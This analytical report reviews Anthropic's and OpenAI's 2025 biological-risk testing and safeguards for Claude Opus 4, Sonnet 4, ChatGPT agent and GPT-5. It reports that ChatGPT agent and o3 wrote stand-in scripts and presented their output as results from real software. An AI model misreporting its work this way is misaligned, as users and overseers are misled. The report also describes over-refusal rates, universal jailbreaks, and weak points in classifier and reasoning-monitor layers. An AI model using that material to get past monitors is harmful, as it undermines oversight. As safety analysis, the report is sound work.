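In another SecureBio test, models tried to design genetic material that would get past the checks DNA suppliers run on their orders. The test covered ten pathogens, and full success with any one of them would have met the threshold. Both models completed only parts of the task. Anthropic was still looking into why the Claude 4 models had done worse than Sonnet 3.7 on one of the six scoring criteria.

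### What the experts thought

*Red-teaming* means having people try to get harmful help out of a model. Deloitte biosecurity staff spent three days red-teaming the ordinary and helpful-only versions of both models. Anthropic asked them whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, and did not have them fill in a score.

The red-teamers reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. They saw some improvement with Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm, and found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. Both models still made critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors". In February, Anthropic had said without that qualification that Sonnet 3.7's errors would have prevented real-world success. Several other outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently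 from any model they had tried.

This evidence is difficult to check because the red-teamers' reports are private, and a different team might have reached another view. But the red-teamers could follow up on a wrong answer to see whether the model recovered, which a fixed set of questions cannot test. They could also judge whether a model was good at the steps that matter most. According to Anthropic's summary, they found that Opus 4 gave better answers on some topics but performed poorly on other key parts of the process.

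### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, although the tests for this were in some ways weaker than those for ASL-3. One test, from SecureBio, asked unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, Sonnet 4 0.37 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 0.41 ± 0.1. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to get about 10%, but nobody had measured this yet. The test had no clear threshold, so Anthropic treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that Opus 4 was below ASL-4. It also warned against relying on such comparisons because they have a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small changes hides the crossing of an important threshold.

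The firm Faculty.ai helped build six computational tasks on analysing and designing pathogens. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of them. Many attempts at the other two scored above it, but Anthropic learned that models could sometimes get high scores by finding published answers, which the tasks were not meant to test. Finally, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with several helpful-only snapshots. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged Opus 4 about as capable as a helpful-only Sonnet 3.7.

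Much of this case rests on Opus 4 being no better than a model that Anthropic had already placed far from ASL-4. That seems acceptable here because the threshold is so much higher, and a model that made critical errors when helping beginners was unlikely to transform a state weapons programme. The same comparison will be a poor way to rule out ASL-4 for models nearer to the threshold.

### What the lines alone would have decided

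The table compares the two models' reported scores with each published ASL-3 threshold and takes nothing else into account. It leaves out red-teaming because that had no threshold.

| Test | Score that clears a model | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | uplift of 2.8× or less | 2.53×, clears | 1.70×, clears |
| Virology task 1 | under 50% | 83%, over the rule-in line | 55%, middle zone |
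| Virology task 2 | under 50% | 72%, middle zone | 63.5%, middle zone |
| Virology questions | under the experts' 22.1% | over the line | over the line |
| Knowledge questions | under 27 of 33 | 17, clears | 17, clears |
| DNA order checks | no complete success | none, clears | none, clears |
| LAB-Bench | below human level on any part | below on one, clears | below, clears |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 get the same result on six of the seven rows. If Anthropic had required a model to pass every test before release under ordinary safeguards, it would have restricted Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7. If it had restricted only models that crossed a rule-in line, it would have restricted Opus 4 because of one virology score and released Sonnet 4 under ordinary safeguards. The second rule matches Anthropic's decisions, but Anthropic did not claim that the virology score proved anything.

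Anthropic's published reasons show that it applied different standards to the two models. It did not clear Opus 4 on the planning trial, although the model scored below the rule-out threshold, but it was reassured about Sonnet 4 on the virology tasks, where the scores were above a rule-out threshold. The first decision is easy to defend because the interval around 2.53× is wide, but the second needs support from other evidence.

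A score in the middle zone calls for further evaluation, which in this case separated Sonnet 4 from Opus 4. In the planning trial, Sonnet 4 performed much closer to Sonnet 3.7 than to Opus 4, and the Deloitte red-teamers independently reached the same view. Anthropic seems to have judged each model on all the tests together, using the thresholds as a rough guide. Its policy had allowed this since it gave up fixed tests in 2024, and a person reading the results would probably have ranked the models in the same order.

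The weak point in the case for clearing Sonnet 4 is the comparison with Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 3.7 in February with a virology score in the middle zone and warned that its successor might need ASL-3. Three months later, Sonnet 4's resemblance to that model counted in its favour. Each step is reasonable, but a company that kept clearing models for being only slightly better than the last one would run into the frog-boiling problem Anthropic had described, in which small increases add up to a large one.

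### Was the precaution justified?

Ho and Berg published their analysis three weeks after the release. They examined eight developers' biological testing and found that outsiders had to take most of it on trust. Outsiders could study the public question sets, but these had mostly become too easy and did not reproduce the complications of real laboratory work. They often could not tell what the private tests' scores measured. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing some details could help attackers, but doubted that this was the reason for omitting the range of scores in the planning trial or how hard the testers had tried to draw out the models' abilities. They added that companies may have a reason to test carelessly and to underreport dangers.

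Anthropic did better than the other companies in this comparison. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published clear risk thresholds for individual tests. Readers could notice the 125% problem only because Anthropic had published its thresholds.

Ho and Berg also considered the objections of people who doubt that chatbots matter much for biological weapons. These skeptics argue that a written trial cannot test manual laboratory skill, or whether someone could get access to the equipment without being noticed. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some force, but that the skeptics may overstate the importance of manual skill. They also noted that people more worried about the risk could reply that quite a lot of people already have access to the equipment. They thought settling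 the disagreement would probably take experiments in which people do physical work.

They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did not rule this out. They therefore considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating the ASL-3 protections.

This argument defends the decision but concedes most of the criticism of the tests. It works because Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was safe, so flaws in the evidence counted in favour of restriction. But if weak tests and high scores on virology questions are enough to justify a precaution, it is not obvious why Sonnet 4 or competitors' models should be exempt. Ho and Berg noted that o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, yet outsiders could not say how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on the virology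 questions, and OpenAI still placed it below High in June.

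## OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's biological abilities with four sets of written questions that it ran itself and three assessments that relied on outside specialists. Most of the results are comparisons with o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 and placed below High. The two models came from the same family, and both could browse the web and run code, but ChatGPT agent combined the long, multi-step research of an earlier OpenAI tool with the ability to carry out tasks on websites through a visual browser.

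### Four sets of questions

One set of questions covers the information a person would need at each of five stages of making a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific and used its o1-preview model to mark the answers, after checking the marking against a biosecurity expert's. With browsing, ChatGPT agent and o3 both scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI did not explain why 20% matters. It had already written in April, in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, that this test was reaching saturation, so the test could hardly distinguish ChatGPT agent from o3.

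The virology set has 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio about experiments that have gone wrong, each with one right answer. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, but it and the earlier models, including GPT-4o from 2024, all beat the human average of 40%.

For the third set, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark and removed the answer choices. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious error in it, gives the result of following it, and asks how to fix the error. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their "consensus" score, presumably for answers they agreed on as a group, was 54%. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model but below both figures.

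In April, the helpful-only version of o3 scored 43% on these questions when it could browse, just above the experts' median. By July, OpenAI had lowered that figure after further work to remove *contamination*, where a model finds a benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. The correction seems right, since an attacker will not usually find an answer key to their problem. But the original lead over the experts' median was only about one question out of 108. OpenAI's 95% intervals account for chance variation in a model's attempts at each question but not in the choice of questions, and OpenAI warned that this can make them too narrow. A simple calculation that accounts for both gives a margin of about nine percentage points either side of a score of 42%.

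The last set is the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge that OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote together and kept off the internet. Every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the experts' consensus of 80%. OpenAI found that browsing improved scores somewhat.

The table compares these results with the ones OpenAI published for o3 in April and for GPT-5 in August.

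| Test | Human score | o3, April | ChatGPT agent, July | GPT-5, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 40% on average (22.1% for the median expert on a harder version in August) | above | above | above |
| Laboratory procedures | median 42%, consensus 54% | 43%, above the median | below both | below both |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | between the two | between the two | between the two |
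| OpenAI's decision | | below High | treated as High | treated as High |

The last row can't be inferred from the rows above it. If anything, the procedures results are evidence for the opposite, since o3 scored above the experts' median in April and ChatGPT agent scored below it in July.

OpenAI's framework gives each automated test an indicative threshold, but the July card compared scores with human baselines and did not call any baseline a threshold. If 40% was the threshold on the virology questions, GPT-4o had already crossed it, and the automated tests alone could not have cleared any later model. If the threshold was somewhere else, outsiders do not know whether ChatGPT agent crossed it. In the framework, OpenAI said it wanted tests with high precision and high recall, that is, tests that flag nearly all the dangerous models and few of the safe ones. A virology test that flags every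 recent model would have perfect recall but would not help distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

The human baselines are also an odd match for a threshold about beginners, since none of the four sets involves a beginner. A model could know more than most experts and still be little use to someone who can't hold a pipette properly. It could also help a beginner while knowing less than the experts, if it filled the few gaps that would have stopped that person.

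### What the outside specialists found

SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, also had eight of its staff try the helpful-only ChatGPT agent. They judged it to be about as good as o3 on tasks that benefit little from finding and comparing several sources, and better than o3 on tasks that benefit a lot. They thought this gave it some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

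To look for progress beyond o3, they chose hard questions that o3 had answered correctly in at most three runs out of ten, along with easy ones as a check. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly. ChatGPT agent got the easy virology questions right but missed all 15 hard ones. This suggests that it knew little more virology than o3, although a model with an 18% chance on each hard question would miss all 15 about one time in twenty.

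ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very difficult biology questions that depend on searching the literature, such as those whose answer appears in a single publication. o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent's result as significantly better, which is a little strong for ten questions. If o3 had a 15% chance on each, it would get four or more right by luck about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which tends to make o3 look worse than it is. But the result is consistent with much better search, and the staff saw the same improvement elsewhere.

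Two private SecureBio tests, on dangerous human pathogens and on molecular biology, produced almost no usable evidence. While SecureBio's staff were working on them, the product apparently changed from carrying out long chains of searches to answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. The testers were using the ChatGPT platform and evidently did not control which version they got, so the low scores are weak evidence about the model's abilities. SecureBio was one of only two outside groups to run capability tests with scored or rated tasks of their own.

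SecureBio also tried three longer tasks. ChatGPT agent got a perfect score on a routine DNA design problem in nearly every run and partly succeeded at a simulated attempt to acquire a pathogen, getting past an error that had stopped earlier models. On the third task, it could not install the specialist software it needed, so it wrote replacement scripts and presented their output as results from the software. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same. An expert would probably catch this, but a beginner might waste weeks on it, so the flaw makes the model less useful to beginners, the group the High threshold is about.

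Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous viruses, spent about ten hours questioning the model. They found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. They could also ask for background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request. A test made up of separate questions would not measure these gains in convenience, which could matter a good deal to someone who does not know what to ask next.

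Signature Science tested whether the model, without its safeguards, could help design new biological threats. Its experts rated no conversation as Critical. They found that the model could summarise the published literature well but gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, with designing something new, workable and dangerous. This was useful evidence about the Critical threshold, but it could not rule out High capability, which concerns help with known threats.

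The last group of tests came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of the agent for three to five hours each and then answer a survey on how much it would help people of different skill levels. They rated its success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. It came close to a subject expert on knowledge questions but was weaker on tasks that needed tools, partly because of technical glitches.

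The experts expected the model to help graduate students most, along with researchers from neighbouring fields who had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills, and that the real threat was "a resourceful novice" willing to persist. The model also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

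I think this is evidence against High capability if "novice" means a typical science graduate, and evidence for it if the word includes the most determined graduates. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which. The seven experts also had to imagine how beginners would do, since none of them watched a beginner try.

### The quizzes for beginners

OpenAI ran an experiment with beginners to test its safeguards. A vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in STEM fields other than biology. They had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, then took two one-hour quizzes, each on a different biological agent and with 10 to 15 long answers. On one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no language model, and on the other they could also use ChatGPT agent.

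| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points (about −3 to +15) |
| Second agent | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points (about −13 to +11) |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, and the ranges in the last column follow from them. For the two quizzes, OpenAI tested whether the model's effect exceeded a benchmark fixed beforehand, and reported p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. These p-values don't show that the model made no difference. OpenAI measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and set the benchmark at 0.6. Given how widely the scores varied, that is a gain of roughly 14 to 16 points.

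The p-value is the chance of seeing a gain at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were exactly 0.6. P-values of 0.95 and 0.99 mean that almost any experiment on a model with that effect would have produced a larger gain than OpenAI saw. The results are therefore decent evidence against a large effect, but they do not exclude a smaller one. On the first quiz, a gain of ten points would be easily consistent with the data.

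Even a perfect version of this experiment could not have shown whether ChatGPT agent had High capability, because the threshold concerns what the model can do without safeguards. The contractors used a pre-release version that had been trained to refuse and had early versions of the filters. Anthropic had given its volunteers a model with the safeguards removed and up to two days to write a plan. OpenAI did not publish a comparable trial of the helpful-only ChatGPT agent, although it had recruited the people and written the questions.

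The quizzes are also weaker evidence about the safeguards than OpenAI suggested. Later in the card, it cited them as a reason to think that people could not assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers. But an hour of testing is too short to show much about the attackers in OpenAI's own threat model, who would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, or about the persistent beginners who worried the seven experts.

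### Adding up small gains

OpenAI argued from the whole series of models rather than from any single score. Its previous models were already on the cusp of High, and small gains add up. That accumulation is a real problem, the same frog-boiling effect that Anthropic had warned about.

Suppose a company measures its models' ability on a scale and believes that the dangerous level lies somewhere between 50 and 70, with every point equally likely. Its current model scores 54, so the chance that it has reached the dangerous level is 20%. If each of the next three models scores two points higher than the last, the chance rises to 30%, then 40%, then 50%, though no release looks very different from the one before. It would be foolish to wait for a release that has clearly reached the dangerous level, because there may never be one.

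But in this example, a company that would tolerate a 25% chance has to act on the first of the three new models, while one that would tolerate 45% can wait until the third. The argument is a reason to act at some point, but it doesn't determine when, and OpenAI gave neither a probability nor a limit that would settle it.

This makes the treatment of o3 hard to explain. OpenAI had used the phrase "on the cusp" since at least February, when it published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) for a research tool that ran on an early version of o3. In April, OpenAI repeated the phrase for o3 and o4-mini and said it expected models to cross the threshold soon, but still placed both models below High. In June, its head of safety systems said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that some of o3's successors would probably reach High.

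In April, OpenAI said its tests had found that o3 and o4-mini could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known threat, but it considered this risk limited because such people already know a great deal. In July, its threat model for ChatGPT agent listed direct help to experts as an additional concern, raised by the specialists it had consulted, and OpenAI said it had put protections in place against that as well. This change in OpenAI's concerns doesn't explain why the April evidence had put o3 below a threshold about novices.

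A fair reply is that any company that moves from one category to another has to do it at some particular release, and the release before will always look much the same. If the alternative was to wait for conclusive evidence, acting in July was better than acting later. I think this reply defends the decision on ChatGPT agent. It does not defend the decision on o3, because a company that believes its models are close to the threshold, and treats its test results as lower bounds, has little basis for confidence that a model is below it.

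OpenAI also never described a result that would have cleared ChatGPT agent. If the previous model is on the cusp and any improvement is enough to cross the threshold, only a less capable model can pass. The effect is close to that of Anthropic's written rule. Because OpenAI had no such rule, it argued its way to the restrictive default in this case, and outsiders could not know whether it would do so in the next.

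The premise that ability was rising in small steps is also less secure than it sounds. On OpenAI's own question sets, ChatGPT agent was ahead on laboratory procedures, level or behind on virology, and apparently behind o3 on tacit knowledge, since OpenAI wrote in August that o3 was "still" the best model on that test. SecureBio reported the clearest gains, which were better searching, better citations and the ability to handle several parts of a problem at once. These gains make it easier for a person to get at knowledge the earlier models mostly had. They could well matter for a beginner, but the evidence for that is largely the judgment of a few specialists.

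### What GPT-5 added

The introduction to the GPT-5 card repeats July's wording, but OpenAI is more candid in the chapter on biology. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of being able to help a novice cause severe harm, and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. In August, OpenAI was therefore describing a model it had designated High as it had described the models before the designation in July.

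OpenAI improved its tests for the new card. At SecureBio's recommendation, it switched to the harder version of the virology questions that Anthropic had used. Every model again beat the expert score of 22.1%.

OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find a mistake in an unpublished laboratory procedure. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. OpenAI stated no such threshold for any other biological test in either card. The score depends on the best two or three of the twelve experts, so a different group could easily have moved it by several points.

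On this test gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point above o3, a difference of less than two questions out of 156. ChatGPT agent had the highest score on the older procedures test, and o3 had the highest on the tacit-knowledge test. The order in which the three models were released was little guide to which was better.

SecureBio was able to test gpt-5-thinking more thoroughly than ChatGPT agent, running each question set ten times through OpenAI's API instead of the chat window. The main results are below, where ± marks the standard deviation across runs.

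| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% ± 1.7 | 42.0% ± 0.9 | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% ± 3.2 | 58.3% ± 2.1 | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% ± 1.3 | 49.2% ± 2.1 | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 44.1% ± 3.3 | not reported |

The experts scored far below both models, even though their questions were chosen to suit their own fields. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 51.4% on the pathogen questions and 51.7% on molecular biology, so OpenAI's models were not the only ones with this knowledge. On four longer tasks, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking was slightly weaker than the helpful-only o3 on two, slightly stronger on one and nearly identical on the fourth. SecureBio also questioned the two models itself and called them broadly similar.

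Testers who relied on the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking would have underestimated what the model could do. That version scored 42.9% on the pathogen questions, about 11 points lower than the ordinary version, and it was also weaker on virology. The ordinary versions rarely refused these questions, so their safeguards barely lowered their scores. The two versions came from different dates, which may explain some of the gap, but the further training to remove refusals may also have damaged some of the model's knowledge.

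By August, the outside group SecureBio had found GPT-5, a High model, about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High four months earlier. The two models can't be put on opposite sides of the High threshold on the basis of these scores. OpenAI said it treated GPT-5 as High so that its staff and systems would be ready for a more capable successor, a reason that didn't depend on SecureBio's findings.

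## What weighed besides the test scores

Besides the test scores, the people who made these decisions had to consider plans already under way, the opinions of specialists who had used the models, the expected cost of the safeguards, and their customers and rivals.

### Plans made before the scores came in

Anthropic was designing the ASL-3 safeguards well before it tested Opus 4. In October 2024, it published an outline of them on the page where it records changes to its policy. The outline described limits on access, *classifiers* (AI systems that sort text into permitted and forbidden) to check conversations as they happen, slower checks afterwards, and a routine for fixing any weaknesses that people found. After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model in any case. It then paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them.

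By May 2025, unless Anthropic abandoned its plan to apply ASL-3 to its most advanced model, no test result could have led it to release Opus 4 under ordinary safeguards. The tests could still have stopped the launch, because the company's policy allowed release under ASL-3 only if it had determined that the model didn't need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified. The tests could also have changed the outcome for Sonnet 4, which the plan didn't cover. If Sonnet 4 had scored like Opus 4 in the planning trial and worried the red-teamers as much, Anthropic would have had little basis for keeping it at ASL-2.

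The tests settled two questions, but for the decision that made the news, they confirmed an existing plan. Testing still influenced that decision, because Anthropic had based the plan on its February tests of Sonnet 3.7 and the pace of improvement they showed.

In its June announcement, OpenAI did not specify which model would trigger the safeguards. A committee of its board had reviewed them, and OpenAI said that running early versions on models that did not require them had improved the software and fixed problems in how staff reviewed flagged conversations. Four weeks later, many of the safeguards that a High model needed were already running.

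This preparation made the designation easier to make, so a company might conclude that a model needs strong safeguards only once those safeguards are ready. In April, OpenAI placed o3 just below High, and in July it placed a slightly better model at High, having finished the safeguards in between. But the same sequence would have occurred if the company had foreseen the threshold and prepared in time, as its framework called for. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a model that looked dangerous before its safeguards were ready, so that caution meant a delay. Neither company reported having such a model in the spring or summer of 2025.

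According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group both recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High and found its safeguards sufficient. A group that has to answer both questions can hardly ignore the safeguards when deciding on the designation, so this procedure does little to remove the suspicion that they influenced it.

### Who judged the evidence

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote a report on what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could do. A second team, Alignment Stress Testing, independently reviewed and criticised the report. The report and the review went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the decision. Because evidence kept arriving, Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. The red team then issued a last version of its report for Alignment Stress Testing to comment on.

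Having critics review the testers' work is better than letting the testers grade it themselves, but both groups work for the company. In describing the process, Anthropic did not say what the critics objected to or whether any objection changed the outcome, so readers cannot tell how much the review affected the decision.

Anthropic also considered how the models' abilities had changed during training. If two models both finish at 60% on a test, but one has been level for months and the other was at 40% a few weeks earlier, the second is more likely to improve with better prompting or a little more training. Anthropic's policy required it to make this kind of forecast before clearing a model. A trend has the same faults as the test it is based on, so a steep rise on a poor proxy task may not mean a steep rise in danger.

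The outside testers' impressions carried surprising weight. In its brief explanation of its choice for Opus 4, Anthropic gave two pieces of evidence: better performance than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and the testers' view that the model was different in kind. People who know they are trying a company's new flagship may expect to be impressed, though these testers had earlier models to compare it with.

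### What staff said in public

The staff who defended the decisions in public were blunter than the official documents. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the reporter Perrigo that the company's modelling suggested a person might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu with the model's help. In the same interview, published on the day of the launch in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

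Kaplan's main reason was the size of the possible harm. Most things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, he said, whereas COVID had killed millions. He said Anthropic worried about a novice like Timothy McVeigh, the 1995 Oklahoma City bomber, getting a much more destructive weapon. On this reasoning, a company can be right to restrict a model even when it is quite unsure that the model is dangerous. The reasoning doesn't depend on any particular test score, and it would also have justified restricting Sonnet 3.7 if Anthropic had been equally unsure about it.

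Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, rejected the view that models only repeat what a search engine would find. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes him as saying that this view "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". Barak added that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought that ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge by giving advice closer to a specialist's.

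Barak's argument about materials explains why the companies worry more about biology than about nuclear weapons. His claim about 2024 fits less well with OpenAI's published results. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had already beaten the human average on the virology questions, and OpenAI had published no trial of the comparison Barak was making, between beginners with the unrestricted model and beginners with a search engine. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, kept to the company's official position.

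Barak and Kaplan both sounded more convinced of the danger in interviews than their companies did in published documents. Both companies kept some details of their threat analyses private, which may explain part of the difference. Vivid examples also work well in interviews, and neither man had to estimate the probability of his.

### What the designations switched on

The safeguards at both companies were mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections across a whole subject. Both companies believed that making a biological weapon with a model's help would take many exchanges over a long period, which OpenAI's analysis put at weeks or months. A jailbreak that extracts one forbidden answer would therefore do limited damage, while a universal one would in effect give the attacker a helpful-only model.

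Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4 read the user's messages and the model's answers as they are produced, and stop an answer partway through if it becomes dangerous. Slower systems check conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers missed. The company pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks, watches public forums and black markets for others, and aims to repair its classifiers within days or weeks. According to Perrigo, researchers had reported one universal jailbreak through this programme by the launch, which Anthropic fixed after paying the finder $25,000.

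OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and checks all of its traffic in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, then a slower reasoning model decides whether each response is safe to show. Staff and automated systems also look for users who are trying to make a biological threat. OpenAI bans their accounts, tries to stop them from returning under new ones, and may report extreme cases to the police.

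OpenAI published enough data to estimate roughly how often these layers would fail together. The model's training led it to respond safely to 88% of prompts written by specialists who were trying to get dangerous material. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a difficult test set. If the layers failed independently, a little over 2% of the specialists' prompts would have got past all three.

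The true figure could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, or lower, because the monitor's test set consisted of borderline cases and jailbreaks that had worked on an earlier version. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told Axios in June that not even one failure in 100,000 would be good enough, and that OpenAI needed "near perfection", with human reviewers catching whatever the automatic systems missed. The published figures were far from that standard, so the safeguards depended heavily on noticing and banning persistent users in time.

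Outside testers also found weaknesses in the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, using inside information that an ordinary attacker would not have, found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before publishing its card and planned to send the institute the updated system for more testing. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, spent 40 hours testing the product and got past some of the layers of protection three times, but never all of them. It concluded that ChatGPT agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure.

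The designations also covered theft, since a thief could run the model without the filters. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls. Any employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a low enough limit would make stealing them slow and give the company time to notice.

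### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic had measured some of the drawbacks before it made the decision. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on artificial examples that a model generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

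That prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a second version, focused on chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Because the human attackers had tested the prototype, not the second version, the study did not show that one system could combine the strength found in that testing with such modest increases in refusals and computing.

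An extra 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals in every million conversations, and these are not spread evenly across users. If a filter for biological weapons had the same rate, 2% of conversations were about biology, and all the extra refusals fell on those, nearly one biology conversation in five would include a refusal. Almost all of the people refused would be innocent, because people trying to build weapons are very rare.

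Refusals of ordinary traffic and computing overhead have both fallen since. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that first examines the model's internal activity with a detector that uses very little compute, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would reduce the one in five to one in forty. Its computing overhead is 3.5% of its predecessor's, and Anthropic estimates the added compute at about 1% of what it takes to run the model. The two figures roughly agree, since 3.5% of the predecessor's 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

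Nobody could count on those savings in May 2025. Anthropic said only that its tests suggested a "moderate" computing overhead for Opus 4, and that wrongly blocked requests would affect a narrow range of traffic. Its standard also anticipated that 5% to 10% of employees would have to work on security, and 5.2% did.

Anthropic aimed its classifiers at a narrow set of dangers. Kaplan told Perrigo that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every misuse of that kind. The company said it wanted to keep the model useful to legitimate users, who might otherwise go to a competitor.

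OpenAI restricted a wider range of help. It trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, actionable help on "dual use" topics, meaning research that could be used for either medicine or a weapon. Its definition of high-risk dual use covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, which OpenAI acknowledged could include work on vaccines and drugs. The company chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block safe ones. On the difficult test set, about 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged was harmless.

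OpenAI hired 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety to attack the system, and 25 of their 179 submissions, about one in seven, reported that the model had been needlessly cautious in a safe conversation. A working biologist would probably meet such refusals less often, because these testers were looking for the edges of the policy. OpenAI said that refusing harmless questions was a more likely failure than leaking dangerous answers.

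Both companies offered vetted institutions a way round the restrictions. Anthropic could exempt organisations from some of the classifiers if it already had a relationship with them and had checked their legitimacy, security and record. OpenAI was still building its programme when it launched ChatGPT agent. Such schemes work best for established laboratories. A student, or a scientist at a small company in a country where neither firm has many customers, can do the same legitimate work but has less chance of an exemption. Teran praised the designation in an NTI article, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, but asked how the programme would balance researchers' needs against security.

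### Incentives on both sides

Commercial pressure mostly favours a low rating. A company that rates its model below the threshold avoids extra refusals, computing costs and security work, as well as the risk of a delayed launch. Claude was bringing in over $2 billion a year when Opus 4 came out, according to Perrigo, and Kaplan said while the company was finishing its safety measures that "we really don't want to impact customers". OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent while competing with Google and Anthropic to sell agents.

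Anthropic argues that its policy turns this commercial pressure into a reason to build safeguards on time, because it can't sell a powerful model until they are ready and will lose customers if they are late. It also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have the best protections. The argument depends on Anthropic following its own rule when doing so is expensive. As Perrigo pointed out, Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying, and faced no penalty for a breach beyond the damage to its reputation.

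A high rating benefits the company because it signals to customers and investors that a model is powerful, and it lets the company present itself as responsible. OpenAI got headlines saying that its product might help to build a biological weapon, and an article from NTI called its approach "industry-leading". Some sceptics think that companies use such policies mainly to advertise their models' power and their own sense of responsibility, and will rewrite any rule that gets in the way of a release.

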